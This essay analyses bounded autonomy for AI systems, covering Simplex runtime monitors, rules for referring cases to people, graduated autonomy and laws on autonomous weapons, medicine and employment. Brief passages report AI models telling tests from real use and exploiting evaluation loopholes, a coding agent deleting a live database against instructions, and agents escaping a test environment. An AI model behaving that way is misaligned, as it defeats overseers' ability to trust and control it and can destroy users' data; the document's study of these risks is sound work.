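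The monitor has to act before the patient is in danger. Suppose a heparin level above 100 is dangerous, the highest permitted rate raises the level by at most 15 an hour, and the chart stops the pump when the level is high. If the system sets a rate once an hour, the monitor must switch to the chart when the level passes 85, since it could reach 100 before the next decision. If blood results also arrive an hour late, the true level may be 15 higher than the latest result, so the monitor must switch at 70. Slower blood results therefore require tighter limits, even if the AI program is no worse.

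*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability for the Safety* (2022) compares Simplex to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, and describes the switching logic as the main challenge. Patients may bleed if the monitor switches too late, but the hospital gains little over the chart if it switches too early.

Engineers also have to decide what happens after the simple controller takes over. In the traditional design it stays in charge permanently, so the system loses the benefit of the complex program after one alarm. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) propose a version that can return control to a neural network and retrain it while the system is running. They applied it to a rover crossing a field of obstacles and to an artificial pancreas, a device that controls insulin.

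Simplex partly answers the objection that nobody could show a system to be safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the aim is to let the learned controller act only while certain safety conditions hold, rather than to make it fully verifiable. The hospital would therefore have to verify the chart, the monitor and the switch, but not the AI program. Sha adds that faults in the complex program must not be able to corrupt these simpler parts, and that the simple controller must run in time. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) proposes a design that stays safe even if the simple controller is wrong, so safety depends more on the part that checks commands.

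The guarantee covers only what the monitor checks. If the monitor checks only for too much heparin, the system could still give too little all week, and the patient could develop a clot. Simplex also requires that a simple program be able to recognise the danger. A weapon has an obvious fallback, which is not to fire, but a monitor that could recognise surrender would need much of the judgement that critics say machines lack.

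### When to refer a case to a person

Some cases fall inside the limits but are still doubtful, and the system could refer these to a doctor. Comparing costs gives a simple rule for when it should. Let *p* be the probability that the system's decision is wrong, *H* the harm from a wrong decision, *r* the cost of a review, and *m* the share of errors that the reviewer misses. If the system acts alone, the expected cost is *pH*. If it refers the case, the hospital pays *r* and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is *r* + *pmH*. The system should act alone when

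*pH* < *r* + *pmH*, or equivalently *p* < *r* / (*H*(1 − *m*)).

If a review costs $5, an error does $10,000 of harm and the reviewer misses 30 per cent of errors, the system should refer any case in which its chance of being wrong is above 5/7,000, or about one in 1,400. If an error did $10 million of harm, the threshold would be one in 1.4 million. By the rule of three, showing that a system met that threshold would take more than four million trials without an error.

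The rule leaves out the chance that a reviewer will change a correct decision to a wrong one. If this happens in 0.2 per cent of correct cases and causes the same $10,000 of harm, each referral costs about $20 more, and the threshold rises to about 0.36 per cent. The rule also leaves out harm from waiting for the reviewer, which would raise the threshold further. Under the rule, a one in a million chance of killing a thousand people is no worse than a one in a thousand chance of killing one, and it makes no difference who bears the risk.

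The threshold also rises when reviewers miss more errors, because referring cases to them achieves less. If they miss 90 per cent of errors, the system should act alone up to an error probability of 0.5 per cent. The higher threshold does not make the system safer. The rule only compares acting alone with referring, and when both are dangerous the hospital may do better to use another treatment.

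It is also easy to measure *m* wrongly. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on AI that writes, defends and tests software, explains why a reviewer may miss more of the machine's errors than of other errors. For each case, let *b* be the probability that the machine makes an error and *t* the probability that the reviewer misses it. The share of all cases in which an error gets through is

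average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*.

The covariance is positive when cases that are hard for the machine are also hard for the reviewer. Suppose half of the heparin cases are easy and half are hard. The system errs in 0.1 per cent of easy cases and 1.9 per cent of hard ones, and the nurse misses 10 per cent of errors in easy cases and 50 per cent in hard ones. Because most of the system's errors are in hard cases, the nurse misses 48 per cent of all its errors, and errors get through in 0.48 per cent of cases. Multiplying the average error rate of 1 per cent by the average miss rate of 30 per cent would give only 0.3 per cent.

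Ghanem expects the covariance to be larger when the reviewer is another AI model trained on similar data. A person may be more independent, but Ghanem thinks this needs measuring too, especially if they see the machine's answer first.

The rule also requires the system to identify which cases it is likely to get wrong, because otherwise it must refer all of its orders or none. Suppose it makes 10 errors in 10,000 orders. At the same rates as before, those errors cost $100,000 if nobody reviews any orders. Reviewing every order costs $50,000 and leaves three errors, for a total of $80,000. If the system could pick out 500 orders that contained nine of the ten errors, reviewing only those would reduce the expected total to $39,500.

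Feng and colleagues suggest that an agent could use its model's reasoning to decide when to consult a user, but current agents are often poor at recognising their own errors. A hospital would do better to rely on warning signs that a simple program can detect, such as a missing blood result or a sudden change in a patient's recorded weight. These won't identify every hard case, but they don't depend on the model's confidence.

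### How a system could earn wider limits

People could relax the limits as an agent proves reliable, an approach that the 2026 Singapore Consensus calls graduated autonomy. The document came out of a meeting that May and had more than 100 contributors, including researchers, AI companies and government institutes. Its companion report on agents also recommends giving an agent only the permissions its current task needs, checking continually that it still behaves as it did when people approved it, and keeping the means of stopping it out of its control.

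A system can also lose autonomy. The companion report cites an approach from Amazon's cloud business that automatically reduces a system's autonomy after a security event. Similarly, the hospital could require nurses to go back to approving every rate for a week after a software update.

Utah's pilot has stages of this kind. According to Healthesystems, doctors review renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions go to pharmacies, and for the next 1,000 afterwards. Becker's Hospital Review and Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* say instead that doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Dinsmore adds that reviewers then check a random sample of about 10 per cent.

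By the rule of three, a clean record over 250 renewals would show only that the rate of serious errors was below about 1.2 per cent, and one over 1,250 would lower that limit to 0.24 per cent. To support the 0.07 per cent threshold from the earlier example, doctors would have to check about 4,200 renewals without finding an error, which would take 42,000 renewals if they checked 10 per cent of them. The costs in that example were invented, so this doesn't show that Utah's stages are too short. They may be long enough if most errors do little harm, or if pharmacists, who can refer any renewal to a doctor, catch the worst ones.

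A good record can also mislead if the system behaves differently when people are testing it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Random checks on ordinary work give better evidence than a special trial, provided the system can't tell which cases people will check.

The companion report's recommendations address agents that are malfunctioning, misused or under attack, but not agents that work exactly as built and effectively pursue the wrong goal. This is a large gap, which the report acknowledges.

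Ghanem bases an agent's autonomy more on the action it would take than on its record. The highest level of autonomy allowed depends on how serious an error would be, whether people could undo it, whether there is time for review, whether something independent can check the action, and whether an attacker could influence it.

| Highest level | Main conditions | Example from software security |
|---|---|---|
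| Acts alone, and people learn of it afterwards or not at all | Errors are minor and quick to undo, an independent check exists, and attackers have little influence | Removing duplicate alerts |
| Acts alone within limits, while a person can veto | There is no time for review, and people can undo the action or an independent check exists; or the action meets all but one of the conditions above | Blocking a source of traffic for a limited time |
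| Acts after a person approves | Errors are serious or hard to undo, and there is time for review | Adding AI-written code that controls logins |
| Advises only | No good independent check exists, and errors are serious or attackers could influence the action | Interpreting odd behaviour in an industrial control system |
| People decide | The decision is about the system or its limits | Widening the limits or retraining the model |

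Ghanem argues that higher autonomy is justified when people can undo the action, an independent check has proved reliable, there is no time for competent review, there are too many cases for reviewers to stay attentive, or delay helps an attacker. In 2025, the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by an American defence research agency, required systems to work without human help. They found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted and produced accepted repairs for 68 per cent of those they found. This result supports letting such systems search for flaws in an isolated copy of a program, where their mistakes do little damage.

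The framework is untested. One of Ghanem's hypotheses is that, at high volume, checking a sample of actions taken within limits catches more errors than having people approve each one. Experiments on human attention make this plausible, but nobody has tested it directly.

Ghanem also says that physical systems need separate treatment because their actions are often irreversible. If the rule were applied to the heparin pump anyway, it would probably require a nurse to approve each rate, since an overdose is serious and an hour is long enough for a review. An implanted defibrillator is a harder case. Ghanem defines an action inside the limits as one that people can reverse within a tolerable time, and nobody can reverse a shock. But the rule in the table would accept an independent check instead of reversibility. The table's rule is more sensible here, since a patient who needs a shock can't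 wait for a doctor.

### How limits fail

Designers can draw the limits in the wrong place. Utah's system reviews a patient's prescription history and asks medical questions. If a patient forgets to mention a recent kidney problem, the system might treat the case as within its limits when a doctor with the full record would not. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to require access to patients' existing health records, and compares the benefits of that access with what American clinicians can usually learn from the information they have when they renew prescriptions. If doctors often renew them without the full record, the requirement would hold the system to a higher standard than people. That may still be reasonable, since one gap in the system's questions would affect every patient who uses it.

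A system can also exceed its limits. Ghanem describes a 2025 trial in which an AI coding agent deleted a live database after being told to make no changes. The company recovered the data from a backup, then separated the agent's workspace from live data and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. An instruction is a weak limit because it works only if the system follows it, whereas a pump's physical maximum rate holds whatever the software does. Technical barriers are stronger than instructions but can still fail, as when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in 2026.

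Commercial pressure may lead a company to widen the limits. Doctronic charged patients $4 for each renewal, according to Dinsmore. If a doctor's review cost $5, the company would lose money on every renewal it referred to a doctor. That is a reason not to let a company set its own limits, though it isn't evidence that Doctronic has loosened its limits. Ghanem wants a named person, independent of the team that builds or runs the system, to approve each change. That person also needs to be able to refuse without losing their job, which formal independence doesn't guarantee.

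Some systems can do irreversible harm within any limits that leave them useful. A heparin pump restricted to doses that are safe for every patient would give many patients too little. Any weapon that can kill its intended target can also kill the wrong person. Limits can make such harm less frequent and reduce how many people one failure affects, but someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Capping the number of actions doesn't help with nuclear launch, because even one permitted action could be a catastrophe.

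### Which objections limits can answer

Bounded autonomy answers many contingent objections well because it doesn't require the whole system to be reliable. The doctor who fears tenfold overdoses could accept a pump that can't deliver them. Someone who doubts that a hospital can verify an AI program could accept the program if a simple, verified controller would take over in time to prevent harm. Limits also help when a system has the wrong goal, although it could still pursue that goal by permitted means.

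Limits that make a system more reliable may not answer a moral objection to it. Suppose an officer allows an autonomous weapon to attack only people carrying guns, in one valley, for one night. The limits may prevent many mistakes, but the weapon still chooses whom to kill. Someone who thinks that only a person may make that choice has the same objection to this weapon as to one with wider limits. They could accept a weapon that shoots down only incoming missiles, because its limits exclude decisions about whom to kill. Similarly, a court could let software schedule hearings but not choose sentences.

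Some people would reply that the officer has already made the decision by setting the limits. Riesen similarly says that people can settle in advance what counts as surrender. Ghanem thinks people must decide what a system is for, answer for what it does and be able to stop it, but need not approve individual actions. Critics who think the target is owed a judgement about their own case would reject both replies, because the officer did not know who would be in the valley.

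A milder version of this dispute arises with the nurse who opposes an unsupervised pump. If the nurse thinks a person must decide how much heparin a patient receives, the hospital could have a doctor choose the rate and let the system adjust it by up to 5 per cent. The nurse might see those adjustments as carrying out the doctor's decision, or as new decisions that also need a person. The hospital needs to know which view the nurse holds before it can set limits that satisfy the nurse.

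## What current laws and policies assume

Whether a hospital may let the heparin system run a pump without a nurse's approval depends partly on the law, and lawmakers seldom say whether they object to autonomy in principle or only to unreliable systems. One way to tell is whether better performance would lift the restriction. If a law forbids a machine to make a decision however well it performs, it treats the objection as one of principle, whatever its sponsors said, but if a company can get permission by showing good results, the law treats the objection as one of reliability.

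| Rule | What it requires | Would better performance lift it? |
|---|---|---|
| US–China statement on nuclear weapons (2024) | People keep control of the decision to use them | No |
| California's SB 1120 (2024) | Only a clinician may refuse care as medically unnecessary | No |
| California's dismissal law (2026) | Employers may not dismiss a worker on AI output alone | No |
| Illinois's therapy law (2025) | Only licensed people may provide therapy | No |
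| Article 22 of the EU's GDPR | No significant decision by a machine alone, with exceptions | No, but consent can |
| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | People must be able to oversee high-risk systems | No, but it may lighten the duty |
| US Defense Directive 3000.09 | Appropriate human judgment, testing and senior review | It bans no level of autonomy, but results affect approval |
| US device clearance, Californian driverless permits, Utah's prescription trial | Evidence or certification of safety | Yes |

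### Decisions that lawmakers reserve for people

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The non-binding statement gives no reason, so people can accept it whether they think a machine must never make this decision or only that nobody could test one that did. It doesn't mention the warning systems that inform the decision, and a president who has ten minutes to respond to a false report of incoming missiles is in control only in a limited sense. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy had already gone further, promising to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision.

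California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers' software, however accurate, from denying, delaying or modifying care on the ground that a patient doesn't medically need it. Only a physician or another qualified health professional may do that, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history.

Josh Becker, the senator who wrote the ban on letting software refuse care, argued that an algorithm can't fully understand a patient's history and needs. The ban would remain even if that stopped being true. An aim of letting only clinicians overrule other clinicians would better explain the law. Insurers may still let software approve care, although a wrong approval can also hurt a patient, for instance through needless surgery. Software that approves care agrees with a clinician who has already recommended it, while software that refuses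 care overrules that clinician and saves the insurer money.

The rule works only if the clinician looks at the case. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to help reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. A doctor can't consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so SB 1120 would forbid such reviews for decisions about medical need, but a regulator would have to discover them to enforce the law.

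The law that California's governor signed in September 2026 forbids employers from dismissing people based on AI output alone. If a warehouse's software selects the slowest workers for dismissal, a manager who investigates may learn that one of them was slow because she was training new staff. The manager would miss this by signing the list without reading it. How much the law protects workers therefore depends on what courts and regulators require managers to do.

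Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores automatically. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The article therefore still covers the score even if a bank employee formally approves the result.

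Article 22 of the GDPR has three exceptions that let a machine decide alone: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. None of the exceptions depends on accuracy, so the article can forbid a system that is more accurate than one it permits, though other rules may still apply to the permitted system.

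The consent exception makes sense if people are owed a human decision, because they can waive it. The contract exception is harder to explain this way, since it depends on what the contract requires. A 1978 French law, a forerunner of Article 22, was stricter about courts. It barred them from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile of that person, even with the person's consent.

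The stated purpose of Illinois's therapy law, enacted in August 2025, is to protect people from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI systems. A qualified and regulated AI system would meet that concern, but the law gives no system a way to qualify. Licensed therapists may use AI for administration and record-keeping. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. These limits would still apply if a trial showed that clients recovered faster with an AI therapist.

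The law also exempts religious counselling and peer support, which people can offer without a therapist's licence. Legislators evidently did not think that everyone who counsels people in distress needs professional qualifications. They may have thought that the counsellor should at least be human, but they didn't say so.

Utah instead passed a law that year requiring mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human. The law also gives a company a defence against some legal claims if it has tested its chatbot and follows a safety policy filed with the state. Legislators in both states may have had the same fears about chatbots, but only Utah's law gives companies legal protection for addressing them.

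### Oversight without a ban on acting alone

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many used in hiring, lending and medical devices. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias.

The article doesn't generally require anyone to approve an action beforehand. A heparin system might comply if a nurse watched several patients' pumps on a screen and could stop each one. The article does require approval for one use, identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Since the drafters required a human decision there, they evidently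 chose not to require one elsewhere.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Better performance would also reduce those risks, but the duty applies even to a system with a perfect record. Makers may adjust the oversight to the system's risk and autonomy, so a safer system may need less of it. The law assumes that oversight reduces risk, which is doubtful where reviewers introduce more errors than they correct. Requiring overseers to stay aware of automation bias may not help much, since instructions failed to prevent it in experiments.

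These duties are not yet in force. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and lending, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The act does not cover military systems.

American policy on autonomous weapons is set out in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once someone activates it, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and it explains how such a weapon can gain approval. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting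 Americans* (2026) quotes it. This does not require a person to approve each strike, though many people think it does.

In a 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government said that human judgment does not require manual control of the weapon, and that the appropriate level of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation. A commander could exercise that judgment by choosing where, when and against what kind of target to use the weapon, which would then operate with bounded autonomy and no human in the loop. The commander remains responsible because, as *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reported, people who authorise or operate these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

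Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The reviewers require evidence from realistic tests. Some defensive weapons, such as those that protect a ship from missiles arriving too fast for people to respond, are exempt if an operator supervises them. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews when a military need is urgent, which is when good evidence is likely to be hardest to get. Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the reviews are because the department has said little about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

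The misreading has practical consequences. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that, after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, OpenAI reached an agreement that referred to existing policy requirements for human control. If those are the directive's requirements, referring to them does not by itself require anyone to approve each strike.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days. His memorandum seeks to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. It also calls for AI systems that are reliable, robust and controllable, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). These aims conflict if the barriers are the tests that establish reliability. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) asked what the secretary would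 do to reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited human judgment.

Testing is probably the more important of the two safeguards. The directive permits any degree of autonomy that passes review, so a revision could keep the phrase about human judgment and still remove much of the protection by weakening the testing requirements. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends using the update to tighten definitions, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. Clearer definitions would reduce this confusion but would not establish how much evidence a reviewer should require.

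According to AP, Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but says people must first be confident that it will deliver violence only where they intend. The directive's design implies the same view. Bradley's objection would no longer apply if people had that confidence, although he gave no figure for how confident they would have to be.

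### Permission that depends on evidence

American law doesn't require a person to approve what a medical device does. In 2016 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved an insulin pump, the MiniMed 670G, that resembles the heparin system. The pump receives a glucose reading every five minutes and adjusts the background supply of insulin by itself, although patients still have to enter what they eat.

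In the main trial, 123 people used the pump for three months and none had a severe episode of low blood sugar. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about one patient in 41 over three months. The FDA accepted this uncertainty, but at first approved the pump only for patients aged 14 and over, and required a further study after it went on sale. Diabetics who set their own doses also have severe episodes, so demanding certainty could have kept a useful device from them.

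For most devices that need the FDA's permission, the maker takes an easier route by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often without a new clinical trial. A rule that requires evidence for permission can therefore still accept fairly weak evidence.

For some software, human review replaces FDA review. Since 2016, certain programs that advise clinicians have not counted as medical devices if the clinician can independently examine the basis for the advice and doesn't have to rely mainly on it. The FDA might not review a program that displayed a heparin rate with its reasons, but it would review the same program if it were connected to a pump. This exemption makes sense only if clinicians catch the program's mistakes, and clinicians in the Kenyan clinics often didn't.

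California's 2018 rules for driverless cars set no maximum crash rate. A company could offer its cars to the public if, among other conditions, it certified that it had tested them and was satisfied they were safe. Test drives alone couldn't prove that, so the state's power to suspend or restrict permission later mattered more than the certificate. The state suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023, after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian, and barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026.

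A regulator who relied only on crash rates would miss some failures. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic signals, and some Waymo cars stopped in the streets with their hazard lights flashing. The company's remote operators seem to have been overwhelmed, according to Carchidi (2026) in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*. Stopped cars can block an ambulance even if they hit nobody. A permit could therefore require evidence of how the whole fleet and its staff cope with an emergency.

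Normally only a licensed practitioner may renew a prescription, but Utah is running a trial of automated renewals. Under a 2024 law, the state's AI office can agree to relax certain rules for a company for a limited time, and its agreement with Doctronic allows software to renew prescriptions. Lawmakers who reserved a decision for people did not necessarily object to machines on principle, and may have written the law when no machine could do the job.

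### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, but countries disagree about whether to add specific rules and whether those rules should be binding.

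On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems agreed on elements for a possible instrument on these weapons. An earlier draft, the group's *Rolling text* (2025), would prohibit the use of weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. This prohibition would no longer cover a weapon that became predictable enough. The draft also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", giving compliance with international law as the reason.

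The draft's measures for such control include limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and a means of deactivating the weapon in time. None of these requires a person to approve a strike. Another measure would restrict the weapons to military objects. Read literally, it would rule out attacks on soldiers, who are not objects, but its stated purpose is to protect civilians. That purpose would give no reason to spare soldiers if a machine could reliably tell them from civilians.

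The final text omitted some of this. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Panama's delegate regretted that the report lacked ethical considerations and practical guidance on human control. France's delegate listed missing topics that needed more work, including limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters. A weapon that can rewrite its limits does not have bounded autonomy. Without the ethical considerations, the text relies more on compliance with the law, which a good enough machine might achieve.

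In a working paper for the experts' last session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting others to objectives that are military by nature, such as tanks. It also wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Engineers might avoid the second ban by making a weapon predictable, but the ban on targeting people would cover even a weapon that never mistook a civilian for a soldier. The ICRC has defended that ban partly on ethical grounds and partly as a way to protect civilians and soldiers who have surrendered. Only the ethical grounds, which resemble Sparrow's argument about respect, would still apply to a weapon that made no mistakes.

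Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit both weapons that people can't meaningfully control and weapons that target people, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

The United States and Russia oppose a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and argue that existing law is enough. In 2023 the US State Department called for clarifying how existing law restricts these weapons before anyone drafted a treaty (Breaking Defense, 2023). At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, the American delegate praised the agreed elements and asked for more time to work out how the law applies. Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions. He accepted that human control helps ensure compliance, but wanted each country to choose its own form of control, and said autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war.

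Both governments judge autonomous weapons by whether they can comply with the law of war. In their view, a weapon that could distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm would need no special ban. Test results could help show whether a given weapon meets that standard, but they could not settle the governments' dispute with the Red Cross over weapons that target people, because that dispute is partly ethical.

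On 21 November 2026, the review conference in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations, but some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group will recommend whether the result should be binding.

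Figures for how many countries support new rules vary because they measure different kinds of support. By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). In October, 163 states backed a UN committee resolution that called for negotiating an instrument. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

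Reuters adds that some observers want states to consider negotiating outside the current framework, so that no single country could block a treaty. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. South Africa's delegate, who wanted negotiations, warned in September that moving them elsewhere could deepen divisions. A treaty without the main military powers would leave many of the weapons unrestricted, but it might still strengthen the public hostility to killing by machine that Sparrow's fallback argument relies on.

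### Proposals for a conditional ban

In *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026), the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, an association of more than 3,000 specialists in how people work with technology, urges the US Congress to prohibit AI in critical applications unless it has certain safeguards and has passed certain tests. These applications include defence, aviation, healthcare, power and transport.

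The safeguards would include showing people what the system is doing and is about to do, keeping it accountable to human decision makers, and protecting it from attack. Tests would have to show that the system performs accurately where people will use it, can detect and correct unexpected behaviour, and helps its human supervisors notice its errors.

The Society uses the word "prohibit", but its objection depends on AI's current limits. It says that AI could be beneficial but is not yet capable or reliable enough where lives are at stake. A heparin system that met every condition would be lawful, and the conditions don't state that a nurse must approve each dose. The nurse who opposes an unsupervised pump on principle might therefore support the proposal today but regret it if such a pump later met the conditions.

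The proposal gives no figure for accuracy, so a regulator would have to supply one. Its evidence also fits some of its claims poorly. It cites Rabanser and colleagues to show that AI is unsafe for fully autonomous operation, but none of their tests involved a critical application. It says that the scientific record supports Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but Amodei's objection to surveillance was not about reliability.

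The Society makes support for human oversight a condition of using AI, even though it cites decades of research showing that people understand automated systems poorly and intervene badly. It evidently expects better design to solve this problem. The experiment with an improved display for reviewing a web agent suggests that better design may not be enough. But the Society would also require tests of whether supervisors can detect and respond to the system's errors, which could reveal when a display only makes people feel confident. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the American exemption for advisory software explicitly requires such tests.

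Carchidi, writing for the New Lines Institute, an American research group, proposes that a government working group consider whether civilian uses need Autonomy Readiness Levels. These would grade how well a system performs by itself when circumstances may change. The US military already grades new technology from 1 to 9 by how far it has progressed from basic research to use. With a similar scale for autonomy, a regulator could require one level for a heparin pump on an adult ward and a higher level on a children's ward. Someone would still have to choose those levels, and even the highest grade would not make a system legal where a legislature has reserved the decision for people, as Illinois has with therapy.
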